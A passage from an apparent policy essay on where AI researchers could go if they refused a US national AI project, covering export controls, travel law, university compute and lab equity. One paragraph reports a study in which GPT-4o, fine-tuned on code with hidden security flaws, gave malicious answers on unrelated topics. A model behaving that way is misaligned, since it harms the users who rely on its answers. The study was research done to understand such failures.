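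A startup would be a more convincing refuge if it bought compute from several suppliers and kept most of its senior researchers for a few years. It would also need to train without data from another lab's models, because it would lose access to that data if a project made those models secret. Under a merger or a ban, the most revealing evidence would be how officials responded when an outside company asked for tens of thousands of chips.

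## Foreign laboratories and the export rules on joining them

If a national project took the chips that American startups need, researchers who refused to join it would have a reason to look abroad. For many of them, that would mean returning to their home country. A source at one lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of its frontier researchers were foreign-born. Harris and Harris also write that "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, but give no figure.

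AI Frontiers reports that nearly 50% of top-tier AI researchers come from China by some metrics. That figure is based on where researchers with papers at a leading conference earned their first degrees, and those researchers work all over the world. Among those at American institutions, 38% were educated in China, about the same share as were educated in the United States. A 2025 memo from Mark Zuckerberg gives a better glimpse of lab staff. It introduced 11 recruits to Meta's superintelligence team, all of them immigrants and seven with first degrees from Chinese universities.

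No lab publishes its researchers' nationalities. Some foreign-born researchers hold green cards or American passports, which changes the export rules that apply to them. Researchers on H-1B work visas generally have up to 60 days after resigning to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. If the project had absorbed most of the likely sponsors, many of these visa holders would have to go abroad.

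### Where they could go

Britain has many frontier researchers, but most work for American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a researcher at one of these labs could not escape a national project by transferring to London. The independent employers are younger and smaller. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about a billion dollars in 2026. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while leading American labs train on clusters of a hundred thousand or more. The Global Talent visa lasts up to five years and does not tie the holder to an employer, although British noncompetes could delay a move between London labs.

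Britain is also the ally most likely to join an American project. It sent its bomb scientists to the Manhattan Project under a 1943 agreement, and it shares more intelligence with Washington than almost any other country. Since 2023 the Defense Production Act has allowed the president to invest in British and Australian businesses as "domestic sources", as it already did for Canadian ones.

Canada would be the easiest country to move to. It aims to process work permits for highly skilled technology staff in two weeks, and when it offered open permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas in July 2023, applicants filled every place within two days. The main independent developer is Cohere, a Toronto company that former Google researchers founded in 2019. It sells models to businesses instead of competing to build frontier models. The government has promised C$2 billion for domestic computing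 power. But Canada's defense industry is so closely tied to America's that the Canadian government would find it hard to stay out of a joint project, or to shelter people the US government wanted back.

France offers more distance. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company trains its own models and has borrowed money to buy about 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data center south of the city. Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, also in Paris, with about a billion dollars to develop AI that learns how the physical world works. A French "talent" permit lasts up to four years and lets the holder's spouse work.

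French governments have long paid for technical independence from Washington, and the country's nuclear program drew on scientists who had worked for the Allies. Bertrand Goldschmidt learned to separate plutonium in Chicago in 1942, then joined the Montreal laboratory. He went home after the war, and in 1949 his team extracted France's first plutonium. An AI researcher could be as useful to Mistral as Goldschmidt was to the nuclear program. But neither Mistral nor AMI Labs makes its own chips, and both would need Nvidia to keep supplying them.

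Israel has a large chip-design workforce, much of it at Nvidia, and a few model developers such as AI21 Labs. Safe Superintelligence has an office in Tel Aviv, but the office's future would probably depend on what happened to the company in America. Jews and their children and grandchildren can claim citizenship, while other foreigners normally need an employer to sponsor them. Israel seems a poor choice for anyone who objects to military work, because its technology industry and army share people and ideas, it relies on American weapons, and young immigrants who become citizens may have to do military service.

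The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans for compute. Abu Dhabi's state-backed company G42 is building a data center complex with OpenAI and other American partners, the emirate's Technology Innovation Institute trains the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia has a state company, Humain. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offers ten-year residence visas and has no personal income tax, although American citizens still owe tax at home. Researchers who moved there would be working on chips that Washington had approved one buyer at a time. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), on July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of favored trading partners because it is a "Major Defense Partner" of the United States, and created a separate approval process for entities there that want advanced chips.

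China has the best models outside the United States, and its companies recruit from American labs. Wu Yonghui left Google to run AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. Since October 2025, China has offered young foreign scientists a visa that doesn't require an employer. The main drawback is access to computing power. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American officials use for chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so a data center could rent roughly 760 of them to Chinese customers before the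 rule applied.

### Whether an ally would stay outside

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together. It would begin with a pilot and, in its fourth phase, "fold in remaining projects". Belfield sees this as more legitimate and less dangerous than a project run by one country. It would also remove London and Paris as options for a researcher who objected to secret work. Belfield would offer allies access to advanced chips as an incentive to take part, and a companion proposal would deny those chips to countries without approved regulation.

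Allies have followed American chip policy before, though not immediately. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan added advanced equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added equipment made by its company ASML in September 2024, according to a note in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs most export controls.) A researcher who moved to an allied country might therefore have a year or two before its government adopted American restrictions. Persuading a government to restrict its companies' sales is also easier than persuading it to dismiss a foreign scientist who has broken no local law.

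### How speech becomes an export

American export rules cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" as information needed to develop, make or use something. Under section 734.15 of the regulations, a person releases technology by letting a foreigner inspect an item that reveals it, or by telling them about it in speech or writing.

Releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a deemed export. Under section 734.13, officials treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in San Francisco who explained a chip design to an Iranian-born colleague with a newer Canadian passport would be exporting it to Canada. The employer needs a license only if sending the same technology to that country would require one, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. Releases to green card holders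 and "protected individuals", such as refugees, are exempt, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*.

Teaching the technology to someone in Paris is an actual export, even if the researcher does it from memory and carries no file across the border. If the listener is a Chinese national working at the Paris lab, it also counts as sending the information on to China, unless an exception applies. One exception covers regular employees whose only nationality is that of a favored country. Another covers other employees whom the foreign company has screened, but substantive contacts in China create a presumption of risk.

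People have gone to prison over such releases. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force project on drones, and took restricted material with him on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. His case fell under the State Department's arms export rules, which are stricter than the Commerce Department's, but a willful violation of the Commerce rules can also bring up to 20 years in prison.

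The Commerce rules exempt three broad categories. The first is unclassified technology that someone has published without restriction, for example on a public website. Section 734.7 extends this to manuscripts sent to a journal or an open conference that the author intends to make public if accepted. The second category is the ordinary content of university courses. The third, under section 734.8, is fundamental research, provided that the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. This is much the same openly published work that federal secrecy policy mostly does not restrict.

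A frontier lab's unpublished methods fail that last test. Under the regulations, a result becomes subject to export rules once a company decides to keep it proprietary. Research on a national project would also fail the test if the government could block publication or bar foreigners from the team. A general reminder that officials might classify something later would not remove the exemption.

Under the export rules, publishing an idea is the simplest legal way to take it abroad. A researcher who had published a training method could explain it in Paris or Beijing without asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for permission. For someone leaving a lab, the obstacles to publishing are the lab's trade secrets and, in a classified project, the secrecy duties they accepted.

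### Which AI technology needs a license

Information subject to the export rules needs a license only in some cases, depending on whether it is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going and who will use it. Most unlisted technology can go to most countries without a license.

For a short time the list included the weights of the most advanced AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule imposed a worldwide license requirement on weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would presumptively refuse applications, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump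 administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the control was still formally in the regulations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. The November 2026 rule removed it, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

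As of December 2026, no export control covers model weights or training methods as such. The lapsed rule covered weights, which are files, but not the methods a researcher would remember. Export controls do cover technology for certain code-breaking tools and for designing and making advanced AI chips, which matters to people who worked on Google's or OpenAI's own chips.

Technology that isn't on the export control list can still need a license because of who receives it. BIS put the Chinese AI company Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so giving Zhipu any technology subject to the export rules requires a license. A researcher of any nationality who described an American lab's unpublished method to Zhipu's staff could break export law, but using general skill and published ideas while working there would not by itself be a release.

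The government could restore a control faster than it could classify AI research. The 2025 rule took effect without prior public comment, two days before its official publication, though companies had four months to comply. BIS can also temporarily control unlisted items it considers sensitive. In January 2020 it did so for software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images, requiring a license for every country except Canada. A similar listing for training methods would give researchers little warning. They could challenge it under the First Amendment, as Daniel Bernstein did with the encryption controls, but might have to stay silent in the meantime.

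### Rules that follow Americans abroad

Another set of rules applies to "US persons", regardless of their technical knowledge. The term covers American citizens, green card holders and protected individuals anywhere in the world, and anyone inside the United States. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires them to get a license to support the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, some missiles, or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes any "contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help, even if it involves no American technology. BIS presumes it will refuse licenses for military intelligence work.

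An American can therefore lawfully work at an ordinary Chinese AI company, but some work there may require a license. In May 2025 BIS warned that US persons might need one to help train models for Chinese companies if they knew the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS can also notify a specific person that a particular activity requires a license, even by telephone, with written confirmation within two working days. In July 2024 it proposed extending the rule to foreign militaries and security services more generally, but the version in force in August 2026 did not include that change.

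BIS applied this power to a whole industry in its October 2022 rules on Chinese chipmaking. It declared that helping to supply or service factories making advanced chips in China could support weapons of mass destruction, so US persons needed licenses to do it. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Within days, American equipment makers withdrew staff from the memory-chip company YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. YMTC asked American staff in core technical jobs to leave.

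Some Americans stayed at Chinese firms by doing only clerical and administrative work, which BIS soon clarified the rule did not cover. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, remained its chairman and later gave up his American citizenship to become a Chinese citizen. The rule was much harder on people with family and careers in both countries. It quickly drove American engineers out of some Chinese factories, but the industry continued to develop without them.

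BIS later exempted individuals working for companies with headquarters in the United States or a list of friendly countries, as long as no Chinese entity owned a majority. The list includes Britain, France, Canada, Israel and, since July 2026, the UAE. If officials copied this approach for AI, Americans could still work at Mistral but would have to leave DeepSeek. Officials would have to connect AI training to weapons or foreign security services, because the 2018 export statute gives them power over Americans' activities only in such areas. BIS made that connection for factories in the chip rule, and it would be easier to make for frontier models that can find security flaws or help design weapons. A ban on joining an ordinary French company would probably need a new act of Congress.

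Former intelligence staff already face a broader ban. Reuters revealed in 2019 that former National Security Agency employees had helped the UAE hack dissidents and journalists. Three of the operatives agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. Congress then barred people who had held sensitive intelligence posts from security-related work for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving. For a few countries, including China and Russia, the ban is permanent. A national AI project could ask Congress for the same restriction on its staff. The restriction would not cover people who refused to join, because it would apply only to those who had held the job.

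### Passports and permission to leave

American citizens need a valid passport to leave the country lawfully, except to some nearby destinations, so the State Department could in theory keep researchers at home by refusing them one. It did this to scientists in the early Cold War. In 1952 it refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport because of his politics, and he missed a London meeting on the structure of proteins. Martin Kamen, who helped discover carbon-14, had no passport from 1947 until he won it back through a lawsuit in 1955.

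The Supreme Court ended most passport refusals based on beliefs or associations in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The State Department had denied a passport to Rockwell Kent, an artist who refused to sign a statement about Communist Party membership. The Court ruled five to four that the right to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress had not authorized the Secretary of State to refuse passports on these grounds. It did not decide whether Congress could have done so.

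The Supreme Court has let the government revoke a passport because of the holder's conduct. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, campaigned to expose the agency's officers abroad, and in 1979 the State Department revoked his passport. The Court upheld the decision by seven votes to two in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), though Agee kept traveling on passports from Grenada and Nicaragua. The department's regulations still let it refuse or revoke a passport when someone's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. That language would cover a researcher who coached a hostile government's weapons lab, but the department would have to stretch it a long way to cover one who took a job with a Paris startup.

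The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would not fill the gap. Redwood Research thinks it could stop a lab from moving abroad, but it does not let the president regulate transactions that ordinarily accompany travel, such as buying a ticket.

Foreign nationals have less protection. Immigration regulations (section 215.3 of Title 8) allow officials to stop a foreigner from leaving if the person has "technical or scientific training and knowledge" that an enemy or potential enemy might use against American defense. The rule dates from the Korean War and officials rarely use it, but a Chinese AI researcher on a work visa fits its description fairly well.

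Its most famous target was Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had come from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American military on missiles. He applied for citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a communist, which he denied, and the Army withdrew his clearance. When he decided to return to China, customs agents seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered him deported but also forbade him to leave.

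For five years Qian had to stay in Los Angeles County and report regularly to immigration officials, partly so that what he knew about American missiles would go out of date. He kept teaching at Caltech and wrote a textbook, *Engineering Cybernetics*, while the military work continued without him. In August 1955, during talks in Geneva, China released 11 captured American airmen and Washington let Qian leave. He led the development of China's missiles, and in 1966 the country tested a nuclear warhead on one of them.

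Qian's detailed knowledge had probably aged by then, but China wanted him because he could judge which designs would work, train engineers and run a program. Five years of university teaching had not weakened those abilities. Dan Kimball, the Navy official who had argued hardest for keeping him, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the country ever did. Qian had tried to stay, and the government's suspicion made him a recruit for its rival. A national project that turned away Chinese-born researchers could repeat the mistake with people who had never refused to join.

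China restricts foreign travel by its own AI workers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China stopped two founders of the AI startup Manus from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. China imposes these limits through informal instructions and employers, so the people affected have little to challenge in court. An American researcher who moved to Beijing to escape a secret project might end up in another one that is harder to leave.

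### Two colleagues who leave for Paris

Suppose an American and a Chinese national resign from the same San Francisco lab in January 2027 and join an independent startup in Paris. Neither has signed a government secrecy agreement. The Chinese researcher has an H-1B visa and no green card. Both know an unpublished training method, and the American has also seen designs for the lab's own AI chip.

Their former employer could enforce its trade secrets against both of them. The table covers only export and travel law.

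| Step | American | Chinese national |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the chip designs at the lab | No license | The lab needed a license, as for an export to China |
| Leaving the United States | Needs a passport, which officials can refuse on narrow grounds | Officials could invoke the 1950s departure rule |
| Using general skill and published work | Free | Free |
| Explaining the training method to French colleagues | No license at present | No license at present |
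| Explaining the chip designs to a Chinese colleague in Paris | License needed, unless an exception applies | License needed, but probably never saw them |
| Moving on to a military intelligence project in China | Illegal without a license | Outside the US-person rule, but cannot pass on controlled American technology |
| Returning to the United States | By right | Needs a new visa |

The American probably needs no license to describe the chip to a French engineer either, because France is not among the destinations, such as China, that are subject to the special requirements for AI chips. The startup would still have to know who else heard the description. Both researchers would need French permits on the same terms, but French ministries vet people who work in restricted research zones, and a Chinese applicant could face more questions.

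If the Chinese researcher had a green card, the lab could have shown them the chip designs without a license, so they might leave knowing as much as the American. But they would also be a US person, so the ban on supporting Chinese military intelligence would apply to them in Paris or Beijing for as long as they kept that status.

Suppose BIS had put unpublished training methods on the control list in December 2026, with a license requirement for every country. The American would need a license to explain the method in Paris, even from memory. Unless the lab obtained a license, the Chinese researcher in San Francisco would have lost access to new work on the method as soon as the rule took effect, and might have resigned for that reason alone. What they already remembered would still be American technology, which the rules cover "wherever located". If they shared it in Shanghai without a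 license, BIS could put their new employer on the Entity List and prosecutors could charge the researcher, but neither step would undo the disclosure.

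## Universities and nonprofit institutes as a refuge

A researcher who refused to join a national project could also leave industry for a university in the same country. Universities let their staff publish, which keeps most of their research outside the export rules, and ordinary academic work requires no clearance. Few universities have much compute, though, so whether a university would suit a researcher depends mainly on how much compute the research needs.

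### The compute gap

The University of Texas at Austin has more AI computing power than any other university, with over 5,000 advanced Nvidia GPUs (the chips that train AI models), according to UT Austin News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025). Most belong to Horizon, a supercomputer the National Science Foundation is funding for scientists across the country. Harvard's Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs and can give nearly 400 of the best ones to a single project without stopping other work (John, *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, 2026). The University of Utah has 264 in its new AI supercomputer. Most academics have access to far fewer GPUs. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing (cited in Allen and Taufer, *Who Gets to Do Computing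 Research?*, 2026).

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center, has as much computing power as 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Newer models have probably used more.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* lists a peak of 20 exaflops (2 × 10^19 operations per second). That figure appears to assume a zero-skipping shortcut that language model training rarely uses, so Horizon is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. The table shows roughly how long each machine would need to repeat Grok 4's training run if it did nothing else. It includes Britain's Isambard-AI and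 Germany's Jupiter, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers.

| Machine | Size in H100s | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 10 days |
| Jupiter | About 24,000 | 20 months |
| Horizon | About 10,000 | 4 years |
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | 7 years |
| Harvard, largest block for one project | About 400 | 100 years |
| Utah | 264 | 150 years |

Even at its full listed speed, Horizon would need more than nine months, and no public computing facility could turn away its other users for that long.

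The main American program for sharing compute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported over 800 projects, according to NSF. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, estimated the pilot's machines at roughly 5,000 H100s and the compute it had allocated to AI projects at about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. The allocated compute is less than 1% of what Grok 4's training run used, and under a third of what Thinking Machines used for the main training run of Inkling. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run a permanent version (Bruch 2026), but the money is for operations, not a new supercomputer.

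British public machines are open to outsiders on similarly modest terms. One of the UK government's routes gives small companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to run about nine GPUs continuously. Projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it.

The largest academic computing commitment in American history is the ten-year, $457 million NSF program that includes Horizon. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu et al., 2026) compares it to a few weeks of one large cloud company's spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, it would spend the NSF program's ten-year total in just over three days.

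### Research that fits on a few GPUs

Much published AI research does not need a large cluster. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs. Institutions with more computing power tended to produce work that was cited more, but some highly cited papers came from institutions with little. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. Both results are encouraging, but researchers choose questions that fit their machines, and citations do not show what they would have studied with more computing power.

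Theory needs the least compute. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires access to the model's weights, which open-weight models provide. Evaluation needs only access to a finished model, although testing one on long tasks can be expensive.

Research on small models can also produce strong results. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford used 1,000 examples and 26 minutes on 16 H100s to improve a model's reasoning. The resulting model, s1, beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. But the team started with an open-weight model from China's Alibaba and took the worked examples from a Google model. If a national project made American frontier models secret, academics would lose access to models like Google's and depend more on Chinese ones.

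Researchers who move to a university or nonprofit institute mostly have to give up large-scale training. Swiss universities and their national supercomputing center came closest to it in September 2025 with Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used above for Inkling, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eightieth of Grok 4's run, and the model was well behind the best open models of the time.

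Researchers who design training methods would be hurt most by losing access to compute, because they learn from experiments as well as final runs. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, on why labs need these experiments: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" before paying for a long run. A professor with four GPUs might be unable to test whether good ideas about training work at scale.

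### Is the gap growing?

Rising frontier budgets are leaving universities further behind. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which examined more than 50 universities, found that their computing capacity grew about 18% a year, against 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If university capacity and frontier training compute kept growing at these rates for two years, repeating the largest run on Horizon's successor would take about 70 years instead of four. The fivefold growth may not last, since labs have also found ways to improve models with less compute. Transformer notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

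In absolute terms, universities can do more each year. In two months, Horizon could complete a training run as large as that of GPT-4, the best model in the world in 2023. That run took about 2 × 10^25 operations by common estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. So four GPUs can now support experiments that once needed a much larger machine, though this depends on someone continuing to release strong open models.

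The value of universities and nonprofit institutes as a refuge depends on the researcher's goal. Researchers who want to understand how capable models work, or how to make them safe, can expect better material to study every year. For those who want to influence the most advanced systems, these institutions are becoming a worse option, and a classified project would make them a much worse one by ending the exchange of people and papers between universities and the labs.

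### Pay, grants and teaching

Researchers who moved permanently from universities to companies earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. They also published 65% fewer papers a year. A researcher who refused the project and moved to a university would regain the freedom to publish but could take a much larger pay cut than these figures suggest, because frontier labs pay much more than most companies.

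Research grants are also getting harder to win. The share of proposals that NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal year 2025, Allen and Taufer report, so an average applicant now needs about five proposals to win one grant instead of four. Universities do not get back the time their staff spend on failed proposals. Professors must also teach, supervise students and manage any grants they win. Research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year at the 90th percentile of computing departments that award doctorates, but barely changed at the 25th. A well-known refuser hired by a rich department would have a very different job from one at a regional university.

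American universities usually hire professors once a year, so someone who resigned in January 2027 might miss that winter's deadlines and not start until August 2028. Temporary research posts are quicker to get. Universities can also sponsor H-1B visas at any time of year, outside the annual lottery, which would help foreign researchers on other kinds of visa.

Most movement has been from universities to companies. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for established companies and 62 to found startups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. But some moves are reversible. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names four academics, among them the economist Anton Korinek and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had joined AI companies while on leave from their universities. Academics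 on leave would have the easiest exit from a national project, because they would have jobs to return to. Professors disagree about whether joint posts at a lab and a university have become rarer, according to Fortune (2025).

Some academics have turned down the labs. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argue that if professors and students keep leaving for the labs, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They also describe what they gave up. Lab researchers use models months ahead of the public ones, and at OpenAI the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor. Chandar is an economist and Frazier a legal scholar, and neither needed a large computing cluster, so their decision is weak evidence of whether people who train models would do the same.

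Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that universities should offer a commitment to the public interest rather than try to match the labs' pay. That might appeal to researchers who refused a classified project on principle, but it would not give them access to AI chips.

### Nonprofit institutes

Nonprofit institutes avoid some of these difficulties. They can hire at any time, rarely require teaching and often rely on donations. However, they are small. In 2025, Epoch AI raised just over ten million dollars and published more than a hundred pieces of work (Epoch AI 2026).

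A small institute can still produce important findings. In 2025, researchers from several universities and Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, and the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The team could do this cheaply because OpenAI let customers adapt the model. Nonprofits that test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, depend even more on the labs' cooperation. If the models became classified, these nonprofits would probably have to get security clearances for their staff or limit themselves to older systems.

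The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, trains its own models and publishes the data and code along with the weights. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia promised it $152 million to develop open models for science, about half from each. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but it comes from the government and the main chip supplier, the two parties best able to cut off a refuser's funding or chips.

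Epoch AI's methods might be less affected by secrecy. It estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build them, and it could do the same for a classified project. Its staff might attract official suspicion without having seen a secret, as Rotblat did after the 1954 hydrogen bomb test.

### If the subject became secret

Academic freedom mainly protects professors from their own universities. Tenure makes it hard to dismiss a professor for an unpopular paper, but it does not exempt them from criminal law. If Congress made certain training methods secret, professors who published them would have to rely on the constitutional rule against prior restraint, like anyone else.

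Many universities do not allow secret research on campus. Stanford generally forbids research that its staff cannot publish, and MIT does most of its classified work off campus at Lincoln Laboratory. These rules suit researchers who refuse a classified project, as long as their own subject stays unclassified. If officials classified it, the rules would oblige the university to stop the work or move it elsewhere.

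Universities have also accepted milder limits. After the dispute over George Davida's cipher patent, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the National Security Agency before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part, and the agency asked for few changes. AI researchers might accept a similar arrangement for dangerous findings, but one that covered ordinary training methods would affect far more papers, and a delay of a few months would matter more.

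The government could also pressure a university through its budget. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after it rejected demands about hiring, admissions and teaching. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful retaliation, and the government appealed. Columbia, which lost about $400 million in grants, agreed to pay more than $200 million to settle. Neither dispute concerned secret research, but they suggest that a university can win in court and that many would rather not sue.

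A law that applied to every university would be easier to defend in court. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court upheld a statute that denies federal money to universities that keep out military recruiters. In 2013, however, it ruled that the government could not require anti-AIDS groups to adopt its views on prostitution as a condition of funding. Congress could therefore probably require universities to protect classified information or let the project recruit on campus. It would have more trouble denying federal money to a university for employing someone who had criticized the project or declined to join it.

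The government could withhold public compute more easily than grants it had already awarded. NSF funds Horizon and coordinates NAIRR, so a refuser who applied for time on either would be asking for help from the government they had turned down, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove retaliation. It would be harder for the government to cut off access to Harvard's cluster, which belongs to an institute founded with a $500 million gift from Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy.

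## Equity, vesting and living on accumulated wealth

Some researchers who refuse would not need another employer, because working at a frontier lab has already made them rich. Most of that wealth is in company shares, so whether they could live on it depends on how many shares they own outright, when they can sell them and how a takeover would affect the price.

### How the labs pay

Labs mainly grant equity as options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, or as restricted stock, which gives the employee the shares themselves once they vest. Grants usually vest over four years, and startups have traditionally given no equity to people who leave in the first year. OpenAI cut that waiting period to six months in 2025 and then dropped it for new hires, according to The Wall Street Journal, which also put the company's stock pay that year at about $1.5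 million per employee. At the top of the market, Meta gave the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke a package worth about $250 million over four years, The New York Times reported.

Anthropic's staff hold the largest fortunes. On November 19, 2026, the company listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus over 1.1 billion other share awards. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) values their holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

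That average is a poor guide to what the typical employee holds. The early options that staff still held at the end of 2023 had an average purchase price of 52 cents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026), so people who joined early gained far more than recent recruits. The platform Hill estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra counted only vested shares and estimated that about 2,800 current and former staff had at least $1 million. If Sacra is right, nearly half of the current staff had vested less than that. Both are modelled estimates because Anthropic does not publish individual holdings.

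OpenAI is still private, but in June it filed confidentially for a listing that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects next year. Until then, staff can sell shares when the company organizes a sale. They sold $1.5 billion worth in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in a sale reported in August 2026, in which OpenAI bought the shares itself at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). In an earlier 2026 sale, Anthropic's staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors wanted to buy, perhaps because staff expected a better price after a listing. Unlike those who waited, people who sold have money that does not depend on what the government does to their lab.

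### What a company can hold over a leaver

Unvested shares put the most pressure on a researcher to stay, because an employee who resigns normally loses them. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a stockbroker who quit before his restricted stock vested had not earned it, even though he had chosen to take part of his pay in that stock.

Companies can also delay when staff may sell their shares. Anthropic let staff other than its founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* reports that employees hired in 2023 could sell up to $25 million each on the first day, which implies total stakes of up to about $250 million. Such limits usually still apply after an employee resigns, so they delay when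 a leaver can sell but don't reduce the number of shares the leaver owns.

Options can be harder to leave with, because many startups give departing staff only 90 days to buy their vested shares. At Anthropic's average option price, 100,000 shares would cost $291,000 and would have been worth $9.7 million at the close of the first day of trading. The leaver could owe tax of about half the gain before being free to sell most of the shares. Some companies allow several years, which removes most of this pressure.

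Signing bonuses give employers less leverage. Since January 2026, California employers can require a worker who quits to repay a signing bonus only during the first two years, and the amount owed must shrink the longer the worker stays. Nasdaq's rule requiring listed companies to recover executives' bonuses after certain accounting errors does not cover ordinary researchers.

### OpenAI's threat to cancel vested shares

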